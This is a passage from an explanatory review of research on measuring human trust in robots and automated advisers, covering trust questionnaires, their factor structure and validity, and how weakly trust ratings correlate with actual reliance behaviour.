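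Twelve questionnaire scores together explained about a quarter of the variation in students' trust in the robot, though with so many scores some of that is probably chance. Students who thought that automation either works perfectly or not at all trusted the robot less, as did those who disliked the idea of working with robots. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about intentions to rely on a robot partner trusted it more. How anxious or threatened students felt did not predict their trust.

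Existing attitudes mattered more when the robot was judging people's psychology. In that group, students' confidence in similar robots in the written scenarios correlated at 0.42 with their trust during the task. In the group that received physical evidence, the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers combined the ratings of confidence and willingness to act, so these results can't show whether some kinds of people will act on less confidence than others.

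### A robot's reputation and the risk of the job

*You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?* (Yagoda, 2013) begins with a US Navy bomb-disposal technician in Iraq who searched a house for a bomb himself instead of sending in a robot. He explained that people had already been walking around inside and that the robot was unreliable indoors. The bomb went off as he turned to leave. Yagoda wanted to know how a robot's record and the risk of a job affect people's willingness to use the robot.

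In a first experiment, 50 people recruited online rated how likely they would be to use each of six real military robots for various bomb-disposal and search tasks. Yagoda used their answers to pick three tasks that suited each robot and three that did not, so "suited" here reflects lay opinion. In the second experiment, a larger online group saw profiles of the same robots with an added star rating (low, medium or high), supposedly from operators, and an official-looking assessment of the job's risk (low or high). Each participant saw the same star rating and risk level for all six robots.

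For every task, participants rated the robot's effectiveness, usefulness and ease of use. They also rated how far they agreed with "I would use this robot", supposing that they had to do the job and the choice was theirs. These four ratings correlated strongly (0.71 to 0.92), so Yagoda added them together. Each score in the table is the sum of 72 ratings, so a score of 288 means an average rating of 4. The table leaves out the medium star rating.

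| Star rating | Robot and task | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Suited | 339 | 330 |
| High | Unsuited | 259 | 263 |
| Low | Suited | 304 | 267 |
| Low | Unsuited | 240 | 156 |

Yagoda used regression to estimate the separate effects of star rating and risk. Each step up in the star rating added about 24 points for suited robots and 31 for unsuited ones, while high risk took away about 14 and 30. Star rating, risk and the interaction between them explained 15% of the variation in scores for suited robots and 20% for unsuited ones. (The standardized coefficients printed for unsuited robots are too small to fit these figures and look like misprints.)

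Risk explained only 2% to 3% of the variation by itself, but it changed how much the star rating mattered. For suited robots, the gap between high and low star ratings was 35 points at low risk and 63 at high risk. For unsuited robots, it grew from 19 points to 107. These scores fit Yagoda's prediction that trust would matter more as risk increased. Yagoda concluded the opposite because trust had changed the effect of risk, but that is another way of describing the same interaction.

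When the risk was high, participants gave unsuited robots with good star ratings about the same score (263) as suited robots with poor ratings (267). Yagoda warns that people might therefore take a trusted robot on a dangerous job that it cannot do. That is possible, but no participant compared a well-rated robot with a badly rated one, and someone choosing between the two might pay more attention to what each can do.

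Yagoda calls the star rating "trust", but it is a robot's reputation, and the experiment did not measure how far participants believed it. The question about use also left out the alternative. If the only other option is to go in yourself, as the technician did, a more dangerous job is a reason to send even a poor robot. Participants who gave low scores at high risk may have been imagining a better robot, or cancelling the mission. (Yagoda reports 329 participants, but the statistics in the analyses imply 356.)

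### Higher stakes

Two studies from 2026 measured trust and intended reliance separately at different stakes. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults advice on financial decisions, such as whether to buy travel insurance. The advice was in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online community. Participants rated whether they would trust it if they were the person described, and whether they would feel comfortable following it. High stakes lowered trust by about 0.11 standard deviations and intended reliance by about 0.16.

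According to decision theory, stakes should affect willingness to act more than they affect trust. But the two effects are close in size, and only four of the eight decisions had high stakes, so other features of those four could explain the results. Kapadia and colleagues also found no robust evidence that stakes changed how closely intended reliance followed trust.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied human advisers who had an AI system check their work. They asked 166 people to imagine being a patient and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician worked alone with a reference book, asked an AI system to check the scan, or had an AI system monitoring throughout. In half the videos the technician made two errors and corrected them, so every scan ended well.

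The researchers compared these ratings with those of 157 people in a lower-stakes study of academic advising, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026). Both studies measured trust separately from how likely participants were to use the adviser again.

Across the two settings, errors lowered trust from 79 to 68 on a scale of 1 to 100 and intended reuse from 5.6 to 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the drops were larger in medicine, though they could have missed a modest difference.

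One result might suggest that intended reuse has separate causes. Among participants who saw an error-free scan, intended reuse averaged 6.2 with automatic monitoring, compared with 4.6 when the technician worked alone and 4.7 when the technician asked for AI help. The advising study had no similar pattern. The difference between the settings fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis but was significant in others, so Kim and colleagues treat it as exploratory. They do not attribute it to stakes, and the settings also differed in format, since the advising study was interactive and the medical one was a video.

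Trust ratings in the same three medical groups were 86, 69 and 70, the same pattern as for reuse, so it is hard to argue that intention to reuse diverged from trust. The average reuse ratings also hide a split. Of the 27 people who watched a technician ask for AI help and make no errors, 14 rated their likelihood of reuse at 6 or 7, and 7 rated it at 1 or 2.

### Why ratings on the same page agree

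Two ratings can correlate for reasons unrelated to the opinions they are supposed to measure. Some people habitually choose high numbers and others low ones, a tendency psychologists call response style. People may also form one overall impression of a robot and let it influence every answer, a tendency known as the halo effect. Both make a person's answers on the same page more alike.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share s of the variation in each rating comes from a common source such as response style, and the rest comes from the opinions themselves. Ignoring random error,

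observed correlation = s + (1 − s) × true correlation

If people's real confidence and willingness correlate at 0.5 and half the variation in the ratings comes from response style, the ratings will correlate at 0.75. For a true correlation of 0.5 to produce the 0.94 found in the security robot experiment, response style and halo effects would have to account for 88% of the variation. That share seems too high, so probably either the students' confidence and willingness were closely related or the students took the two questions to mean much the same thing.

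That experiment still shows signs of inflation. After the task, students filled in a separate trust questionnaire about the same robot, and their scores correlated at only 0.50 with their ratings from the scenes. The questionnaire covered somewhat different qualities, which probably explains part of the gap. In the written scenarios, students' answers depended more on which robots they were rating than on which question they were answering. Answers to the two questions about the same set of robots correlated at 0.81 for physical evidence and 0.87 for psychological evidence, while answers to the same question about the two sets correlated at 0.69 for confidence and 0.65 for willingness.

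Averaging over scenes can also hide differences. A student who was more willing than confident after the 12 warnings, and less willing than confident after the 12 all-clears, could have the same average for willingness as for confidence. The students as a group showed no such pattern, but individuals may have.

Researchers can remove much of the effect of response style by comparing each person's ratings with that person's own average. When Kapadia and colleagues did this, people still tended to intend to rely more on the advice they trusted more, so the link did not come only from people who rated all advice highly. The method does not remove halo effects, because someone who likes a particular piece of advice may rate it higher on both measures. Kapadia and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations and do not claim that trust caused the intention to rely.

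### From intentions to acts

Even if people report their willingness accurately, they may not act on it. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention, then measured their behaviour. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36.

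Some of the change in behaviour probably had other causes. In a later review, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) note that Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments whose treatments barely affected intentions (0.07 standard deviations) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. The other set of experiments changed intention by 0.59 more than these did and behaviour by 0.16 more, a little over a quarter as much. The comparison is rough because the two sets may have differed in other ways. Later reviews found changes of 0.45 in intention and 0.15 in behaviour for exercise, and 0.64 and 0.41 for exercise and diet together.

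Conner and Norman also report average correlations from several hundred studies that followed people over time. Attitudes correlated with intentions at 0.51, intentions with later behaviour at 0.42, and attitudes with later behaviour at 0.30. A correlation of 0.94 between confidence and willingness therefore does not justify expecting confidence to predict behaviour nearly as well.

These figures may not carry over to robots' advice. People who intend to exercise have to act on that intention repeatedly, while someone who receives a robot's warning may act within seconds and has little time to change her mind. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and at 0.27 among the rest. But a student who has never faced a bomb has little basis for predicting what she would do, and her intention might change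 if she faced one.

The main argument for using ratings anyway is that some situations are too dangerous to stage. Researchers cannot send students into a house with a real bomb, and even experiments in which people reverse their threat judgments on a robot's advice must use imaginary threats. Ratings also let researchers cover many situations quickly, as in the security robot experiment, which used 24 scenes.

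This argument is strongest for comparing situations. Each student in that experiment rated both scenes that fitted the robot's verdict and scenes that did not, so response style cannot explain why ratings fell from about 4 to about 2.5. The argument is much weaker for estimating how often people would follow the robot, because researchers cannot convert an average willingness of 3.44 out of 5 into a follow rate.

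Researchers could learn more from ratings by asking one group about confidence and another about willingness, so that neither answer influences the other. They could also state how bad each kind of mistake would be and, as proposed in the security robot study, tell participants how common threats are and how often the robot is right. With this information, researchers could work out how confident participants ought to be and whether that confidence is enough to justify acting.

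## What trust questionnaires measure

Psychologists often measure trust with a scale, a set of statements ("items") that people rate, instead of a single question. They average the ratings, so a slip or an odd reading of one item matters less. But the average may combine several things, such as how sure someone is that a system is right, how honest it seems, and how long they have known it.

### The 12-item trust scale

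The most widely used trust scale comes from a 1998 report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the scale in a journal in 2000. In a conference paper, *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems*, the developers had objected that earlier questionnaires were not based on data and did not separate trust from distrust. They therefore started with words related to trust, grouped similar words into clusters and wrote 12 statements. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

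The statements cover quite different ideas. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) calculated how closely ratings of each statement correlated with people's intention to follow an AI system's recommendation, in six groups of about 90 people. This table shows the lowest and highest correlations across the groups for seven of the statements, with ratings of negative statements reversed.

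| Item | Main idea | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| "I can trust the system" | Overall trust | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| "I am confident in the system" | Confidence | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| "The system is reliable" | Performance | 0.71 to 0.92 |
| "I am wary of the system" | Caution | 0.63 to 0.79 |
| "The system has integrity" | Principles | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" | Deception | 0.31 to 0.73 |
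| "I am familiar with the system" | Experience | 0.29 to 0.42 |

The confidence item comes closest to measuring confidence in an analysis, but it concerns the system as a whole. The scout robot's partner could rate their confidence in the robot 6 out of 7 and still doubt today's all-clear because the building is full of smoke. Familiarity has the weakest link with intention, which is unsurprising because people can know a system well from often watching it fail. The familiarity item still counts as much towards the average as the confidence item.

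### How researchers test a scale

In factor analysis, researchers look for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who find a system dependable also tend to find it reliable, one underlying quality, or factor, may explain both ratings. An exploratory analysis derives the groups from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers specify the groups in advance and check the model's fit, which is how well it reproduces the correlations between items.

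Internal consistency is how closely the items agree with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with equally spread ratings and an average correlation of r,

alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) recommends an alpha of at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. It also recommends staying below 0.95, or even 0.9, because a higher value suggests that some items are redundant.

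A high alpha does not show that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose a scale contains two sets of six items, and the items correlate at 0.7 within each set but not at all between the sets. The scale measures two unrelated things, yet its alpha is 0.85.

A scale is valid if it measures what its developers intended. Researchers test convergent validity by checking whether scores correlate with measures of related ideas, such as a general tendency to trust machines. They test criterion validity by checking whether scores predict an outcome that should depend on trust, such as following advice.

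Jian and colleagues' scale became popular without most of this evidence. Reviewers for a George Mason University database of human-robot interaction scales credited the original paper with 6 of the 13 steps on their checklist, and listed no test of internal consistency or validity. They also could not tell whether the developers had tested the final statements, because the data in the paper came from ratings of single words.

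### One factor or two

In the original data, trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95, so the developers treated them as opposite ends of one dimension. Some researchers therefore reverse-score the five distrust items and average all 12 items. Others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches with 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched a video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and saw one system behave well and the other badly. When the car behaved badly, it appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian. The badly behaved chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

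A model with one factor fitted the ratings poorly. It scored 0.887 on the comparative fit index, below the researchers' minimum of 0.95, while a model with separate trust and distrust factors scored 0.952. Both models exceeded the usual limit of 0.06 on a measure of error, with the one-factor model scoring 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately and never combine them.

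McGrath and colleagues judged the 12-item scale valid, but their data also suggest two factors. They gave 270 Americans short stories about AI systems that had performed well or badly, and gave another 270 people stories about systems that had treated users fairly or unfairly. An exploratory analysis of the first group's ratings produced two factors. In the second group, a two-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.96 and an error of 0.09. They did not test a one-factor model. They still averaged all 12 items, arguing that an alpha of 0.94 suggests the items measure something similar. That is weak support for a single score, because two unrelated sets of items can also produce a high alpha. Both teams found two factors, so they disagree mainly about scoring.

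A single average score can hide differences between people. Someone who has never used a chatbot might answer 1 to every item because they have no reason to trust or distrust it. With the distrust items reversed, their average is 3.5. Someone who has seen the chatbot succeed and fail might average 3.5 on the trust items and 4.5 on the distrust items before reversal, which also gives 3.5 overall. The first person needs information about the chatbot, while the second may need help telling its good answers from its bad ones.

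The two factors may only reflect how the developers worded the items. The distrust items are all negative statements and the trust items all positive, and people can respond differently to negative wording whatever the topic. Both teams acknowledge this possibility. Scharowski and colleagues reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that positive emotions were moderately related to trust but only weakly to distrust. A more direct test would be to add a negative statement about trust, such as "I lack confidence in the system". If it grouped with the distrust items, wording would be the likelier explanation.

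### The three-item version

Answering twelve items takes time and interrupts whatever people are doing, so McGrath and colleagues also made a short version. They chose items on confidence, reliability and overall trust, which correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with intention. They tested both versions in two studies with 362 new people, who read about an AI assistant that helps choose a phone plan. In one study the assistant had performed well or badly, and in the other it had ranked plans fairly or favoured sponsors. About 90 people in each study answered each version.

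The table shows how much of the variation in intention McGrath and colleagues could explain before and after adding the trust score. The "before" figures already control for age, education, gender, general tendency to trust and which story people read.

| Study | Full scale | Three items |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad performance | 54% to 80% | 63% to 85% |
| Fair or unfair ranking | 58% to 76% | 51% to 88% |

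The short version predicted intention about as well as the full one. But its alpha was 0.97 in both studies, which for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between items, so people were in effect answering the same question three times. The short version avoids mixing ideas because it leaves out most of those in the full version, including honesty and caution.

McGrath and colleagues point out that scores on the short version still fell when the assistant favoured sponsors. But in that story the user also ended up with an overpriced plan, so people may have been reacting to poor performance rather than dishonesty.

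The intention measure has a similar problem. People rate three statements: that they expect to follow the recommendation, would follow it and would like to follow it. The measure's alpha was also 0.96 or 0.97, so people barely distinguished between wanting to follow the recommendation and expecting to. The scout's partner might well distinguish them, because she would like to skip the protective gear but expects to wear it. Nobody in these studies had to act on the recommendation. People also rated trust and intention one after the other on seven-point scales, so shared response habits probably inflated the link between them.

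### A scale about one piece of advice

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire about a particular piece of advice and compares people's answers with what they did. An AI model wrote 60 candidate items. Automated checks cut these to 28, and ratings by ten experts cut them to five trust items and five distrust items. One trust item is "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and one distrust item is "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks".

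The researchers then gave 385 people in the UK one of 27 descriptions of real patients' symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a non-emergency appointment and looking after themselves at home. They read advice from an AI model, chose again and filled in the questionnaires.

As with the switch rate, Kopka and colleagues counted only the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, and recorded whether each one switched to the advised option. Someone who first chose emergency care, was advised to stay at home and settled on an appointment would therefore count as not relying on the advice, even though they moved towards it. The score also doesn't depend on whether the advice was right.

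The correlations with reliance in the published paper differ slightly from those in a preprint from December 2025.

| Measure | Preprint | Published paper | 95% confidence interval (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trust items | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Jian and colleagues' scale | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |
| New distrust items | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |

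Trust in this particular advice predicted behaviour much better than a general tendency to trust technology. The gap between 0.35 and 0.07 is too large to attribute to chance, even with 146 people. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern for intention. A general tendency to trust machines explained at most 14 percentage points of the variation in intention, while trust in the particular system added at least 18, even though they entered it into the model last.

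The advantage over Jian and colleagues' scale is less certain. If the two questionnaires correlated as strongly among these 146 people as in the whole sample (0.67), a gap like the one between 0.35 and 0.24 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The new items may also have had an unfair advantage, because Kopka and colleagues based them on a definition of trust, "willingness to follow health advice", that is already close to the behaviour they wanted to predict. Participants also answered after making their final choice, so some may have reported trust that justified it.

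The best of these measures accounts for only about 12% of the variation in who switched, and it does not separate confidence from willingness. One trust item is about whether the advice should lead to better health, and another is about feeling comfortable following it. The trust items correlated at 0.70 to 0.79, and the score averages them, so it cannot show whether confidence or willingness mattered more when people changed their minds.

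### Many measures with the same name

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 30 kinds of measure that researchers had used. Sixteen were self-reports. Others recorded behaviour, such as how often people agreed with a system or took over from it, and a few recorded bodily signals such as heart rate. Most commonly, researchers wrote their own questions, often a single one about how much people trusted the system.

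One study of "trust" may therefore have measured a personality trait and another a rate of agreement. In behavioural measures, researchers take both quick acceptance of a recommendation and a slow reaction to an alarm as signs of trust, the latter because someone who trusts the automation may have stopped paying attention. They usually count checking a system's advice as distrust, although a person with plenty of time might sensibly check advice that is very likely to be right.

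Razin and Feigh mapped the terms in different questionnaires onto one another to show where they name the same idea. They believe the questionnaires capture parts of a common psychological model, but they leave open how a degree of belief becomes a yes-or-no decision. That step depends on the action threshold, which a trust score does not measure.

The variety has continued. Akyurt (2026), in *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, coded 263 trust items from 63 studies published between 2023 and 2026.

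Researchers also often change the wording of established scales. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even this change can affect answers, because people judge a technology differently depending on what researchers call it. Gutzwiller, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"*, warn that changing parts of a validated scale can easily undermine it. Evidence of validity applies to the wording tested, so researchers need to test a changed version again. Scharowski and colleagues themselves replaced "system" with "AI", and their results apply to that version.

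Even an unaltered scale cannot show whether trust is well calibrated. A score of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular level of reliability, so researchers cannot say whether it is too high for a robot that is right 80% of the time. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) also found that Jian and colleagues' scale skews towards positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore poor evidence that people trust a system too much. Comparing two groups' scores on the same wording is safer.

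### When and how often to ask

Researchers usually give the 12-item scale at the end of a task or a block of trials. By then people may have forgotten how they felt earlier, and one score cannot show how trust changed. If the scout robot was right about 20 buildings and then wrong about two, its partner's final rating might mostly reflect the two errors. Asking more often shows how trust changes, but each interruption can make people perform worse at the task.

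Kohn and colleagues describe a compromise in which people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Researchers can ask this dozens of times, but the answers don't show how much people trust the system. For other quick measurements, they recommend taking items from a validated scale instead of inventing new ones. They suggest measuring people's general tendency to trust before they use the system, because their experience with it soon matters more.

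To find out whether confidence predicts a decision, researchers should ask about confidence after the system gives its advice but before the person decides or learns the outcome. The question might make people think harder about the advice. Leaving it out for a random half of participants would show whether asking changes what people do.

### Wording questions about confidence and willingness

"How confident are you in the robot?" could refer to its record, its honesty or its latest report. "How willing are you to rely on it?" leaves out what relying would involve and what might go wrong. People can answer both with the same general impression. For the scout's partner, these questions would be more distinct:

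- **Confidence:** "The robot has reported that this building is safe. What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that this report is correct?"
- **Willingness:** "Putting on protective gear takes 1 minute. Entering a dangerous building without it costs you 60 minutes. How likely are you to go in without the gear?" (from 1, "certain not to", to 7, "certain to")

The confidence question is about one report and does not mention trust, comfort or following advice. The answer is a percentage, so researchers can compare it with how often such reports are right. The willingness question describes a specific act, the alternative and the consequences of a mistake. It is about what people would do, not what they would like to do. It leaves out the phrase "based on the robot's recommendation" because someone might go in without gear for another reason. Asking it before and after the robot reports would show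 how much the report changed the person's plans.

These wordings are untested, so researchers should try them in a small study first. They could give two groups the same all-clear but tell only one that someone inside is calling for help and every minute counts. That group should be more willing to go in without gear, but no more confident in the report. If confidence rises too, people are probably letting the consequences affect how likely they think the robot is to be right. The researchers could then keep the consequences the same and tell one group that the robot's gas sensor is unreliable in smoke. Confidence should fall in that group, but willingness should fall only if some people had been confident enough to go in without gear.

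## How strongly trust and reliance correlate

Researchers often measure trust by counting how many times people follow a system. This is valid only if people who trust a system more also rely on it more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged published correlations between trust ratings and behaviour and got 0.15. Patton and Wickens (2024) describe the average as "quite low" in a later version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*.

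### Patton and Wickens's review

For the 2023 version, Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the main annual human factors conference for papers on trust and either "reliance", "compliance" or "dependence". A paper qualified if it reported both a questionnaire measure of trust and a behavioural measure of reliance, such as agreeing with an aid or switching a machine to automatic control. Patton excluded papers that reported only accuracy, which does not show how often people followed the aid.

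The 25 correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. An average of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both follow the usual bell curve, about 55% of people with above-average trust will also rely on the system more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. (The dissertation also gives the average as 0.13 and 0.11 in later chapters, but 0.15 is the figure that matches its table of correlations.)

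Patton analysed monitoring separately and found that people who trusted a system more tended to watch it less, with an average correlation of −0.14. The correlation was positive in one study, where participants had to click to see extra information, which takes more effort than glancing at a display. Without that study the average was −0.31, and Patton suggested that monitoring might be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence for this is thin because the −0.31 comes from only 41 people, in one sample of 35 that Patton counted twice and another of six. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero.

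Patton also looked at how trust and reliance change when researchers change a system's reliability. In the dissertation, Patton could say only that both rose as reliability did. The 2024 article adds that trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance. This can happen even when people rely on a good system as much as they should. Suppose engineers improve the scout robot from 60% to 90% reliable. If its partner has no other information and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her trust should rise, but she should follow every recommendation both before and after the improvement.

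### Problems with the average

About half the weight in Patton's table comes from one experiment. In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (2020), Chien, Lewis and colleagues had 360 students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey steer five simulated drones while an automatic planner offered new routes. Trust correlated with accepting the routes at 0.30 in a condition that didn't show which danger the planner was avoiding, and at 0.09 in one where the map marked the danger.

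Each of these correlations comes from about 90 people. Patton lists 360 for each, but that was the size of the whole experiment, which had four conditions. Patton also includes separate correlations for the three countries, which come from the same students as the 0.30 correlation.

Other papers contribute several correlations that seem to come from the same people. One paper reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance on all-clears but left out a non-significant one between trust and compliance. The table shows how much these problems matter.

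| Way of averaging | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All 25 values, counted equally | 0.15 |
| The same, with the missing value counted as zero | 0.14 |
| Weighted by the sample sizes in Patton's table | 0.165 |
| Weighted, with about 90 people for each of Chien and colleagues' conditions and no separate values for countries | 0.11 |
| The same, with repeated values from one sample averaged first | 0.18 |

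The average correlation is small however it is calculated. Patton calls the 0.15 a weighted average, but it matches the unweighted one. The range, from −0.23 to 0.71, is less reliable than the average because both extremes come from small experiments. The 0.71 comes from six people and has a 95% confidence interval of −0.24 to 0.97, while the −0.23 comes from 18 people.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

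Most of these correlations compare different people, so they don't show what happens when one person's trust changes. Suppose one partner rates the scout robot 3 out of 10 for trust and follows it 70% of the time, while another rates it 7 and follows it 60% of the time. After a good month, both ratings rise by 2 points and both follow rates rise by 10 percentage points. Each partner's trust and reliance have risen together, but the partner who trusts the robot more still follows it less often.

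Correlations are much higher when people rate their trust just before each decision. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients, with advice from a simulated AI assistant. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. For cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the assistant's, the researchers grouped the decisions by the latest trust rating and calculated how often participants in each group switched to the assistant's answer. Across these groups, trust and switch rate correlated at 0.80 to 0.95.

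These figures are not comparable with 0.15, because averaging over many decisions removes most of the noise. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale and the switch rate rose steadily from 20% at a rating of 0 to 80% at a rating of 10, the average switch rates would correlate perfectly with trust, but the individual decisions would correlate with it at only 0.38. Srinivasan and Thomason also pooled everyone's decisions, so people with generally low trust supplied more of the low-trust decisions, and the result mixes differences between people with changes in each person's trust. The differences in behaviour were still large, with doctors accepting 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

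Pooling groups can even reverse a correlation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, trust as measured by a questionnaire correlated with following an AI system's advice at 0.43 overall, but at −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 in the three groups that saw different kinds of explanation or none. These figures can all be right only if the kind of explanation accounts for more than half of the variation in trust and agreement. That seems unlikely, so one of them may be wrong. The same figures appear in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

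### Why a real link can look weak

Noise in either measure lowers a correlation. Psychologists can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise if they know the reliability of each measure, meaning how consistent its scores are:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of trust scores × reliability of behaviour scores)

Suppose the trust scores have a reliability of 0.9, close to the 0.87 for the questionnaire in one of Patton's experiments, and the behaviour scores have one of 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.15 then becomes 0.15 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.15 ÷ 0.6 = 0.25.

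The 0.4 is an assumption, but it is plausible for a short experiment. If decisions correlate with each other at 0.1 on average, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives a reliability of 0.4 for a follow rate based on six decisions and 0.77 for one based on 30. With 30 decisions, the corrected correlation would be only 0.18. For the correction to raise 0.15 to 0.5, the behaviour scores would need a reliability of 0.1, so noise alone is unlikely to account for the lack of a strong link.

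A correlation also shrinks when nearly everyone behaves the same way. Suppose 50 partners have high trust in the scout robot and 50 have low trust, and each makes one decision. If 49 of the high-trust partners and 45 of the low-trust partners follow the robot, the correlation is only 0.17, although low-trust partners are five times as likely to reject the advice. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. It is common when wrongly ignoring a warning is much worse than wrongly following one, because almost everyone then follows the warning whether or not they trust the system.

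A general trust rating leaves out what people know about the case at hand. Trust questions about the advice itself can correlate more strongly with reliance. Kopka and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.35 for health advice. General ratings can also correlate with reliance more strongly than Patton's average, and the correlation was 0.43 in an experiment with a simulated reconnaissance robot.

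Chien and colleagues explained their results by arguing that trust should matter less when people can check the advice themselves. When the map marked the danger, American and Turkish students accepted more than twice as many of the planner's routes (13.2 on average, up from 5.5), but their acceptance seemed to depend less on trust (a correlation of 0.09, down from 0.30). The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With about 90 people in each condition, a gap this large between the correlations would arise by chance about 15% of the time if there were no real difference.

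People may also rely on a system they distrust because they are too busy to do otherwise or have no alternative. The evidence on workload is mixed. Of the three studies Patton could use, one found that people watched an automated task less when they were busier, although their trust had not changed. In another, people also watched less when busier, but trusted the system less. The third found that a heavier workload raised both trust and compliance, while reliance on all-clears was highest when the workload was light.

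When risk is low, people can rely on a system they distrust. In *Does Trust Even Matter?*, Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that people who said they distrusted self-driving vehicles still chose to use them, and suggested introducing the vehicles in controlled, low-risk places. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated one assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but followed its advice on 61% of final trials.

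### Trust minus self-confidence

Someone deciding whether to use a system often has one main alternative, which is to do the job without it. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that people's use of an automatic controller correlated strongly with the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, set out the equation that Lee and Moray used to predict the share of control that a person gives to the machine. Without its random term, it is

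share now = a × previous share + b × (trust − self-confidence) + c × personal bias

The first term reflects habit, and the last reflects a person's general preference for manual or automatic control. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 10 percentage points, and two operators have no such preference. Both rate their trust at 8 out of 10, and both used automatic control 40% of the time in the last period. The equation predicts that an operator whose self-confidence is 5 will now use it 20 + 30 = 50% of the time, while one whose self-confidence is 9 will use it 20 − 10 = 10% of the time. Trust ratings alone could not explain this difference, because both operators gave the same rating.

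This comparison resembles the decision-theory rule that people should keep their own answer if it is more likely to be right than the aid's. But the ratings are not probabilities. Someone might give 8 out of 10 both to a machine they expect to be right 95% of the time and to their own skill at a task they get right 80% of the time.

Patton tested the idea in three experiments in which people could turn an aid on or off. In the first, about 150 students dispatched trucks as soon as the trucks were full while also matching package codes. The aid signalled when a truck was full and was right about 86% of the time. After trying the task with and without the aid, students chose twice whether to have it on. Those who never turned it on trusted it less than the others, but trust did not differ detectably between those who used it once and those who used it twice. Self-confidence was highest among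 students who never used the aid, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it twice. The gap between self-confidence and trust was also largest among those who never used it. Students gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit what they had done.

In the second experiment, 50 people recruited online had to work out which ship on a screen was hunting or shadowing theirs. They were right 43% of the time with an aid and 26% without it. When they could choose whether to use the aid, their use of it correlated at 0.25 with trust and 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the two barely differ. People who were less accurate without the aid were no more likely to turn it on (the correlation was 0.007).

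The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and varied the number of ships. The table shows how often participants used the aid and how closely use correlated with each rating.

| Ships | Aid on | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 78% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| 28 | 83% | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.28 |
| All | | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.32 |

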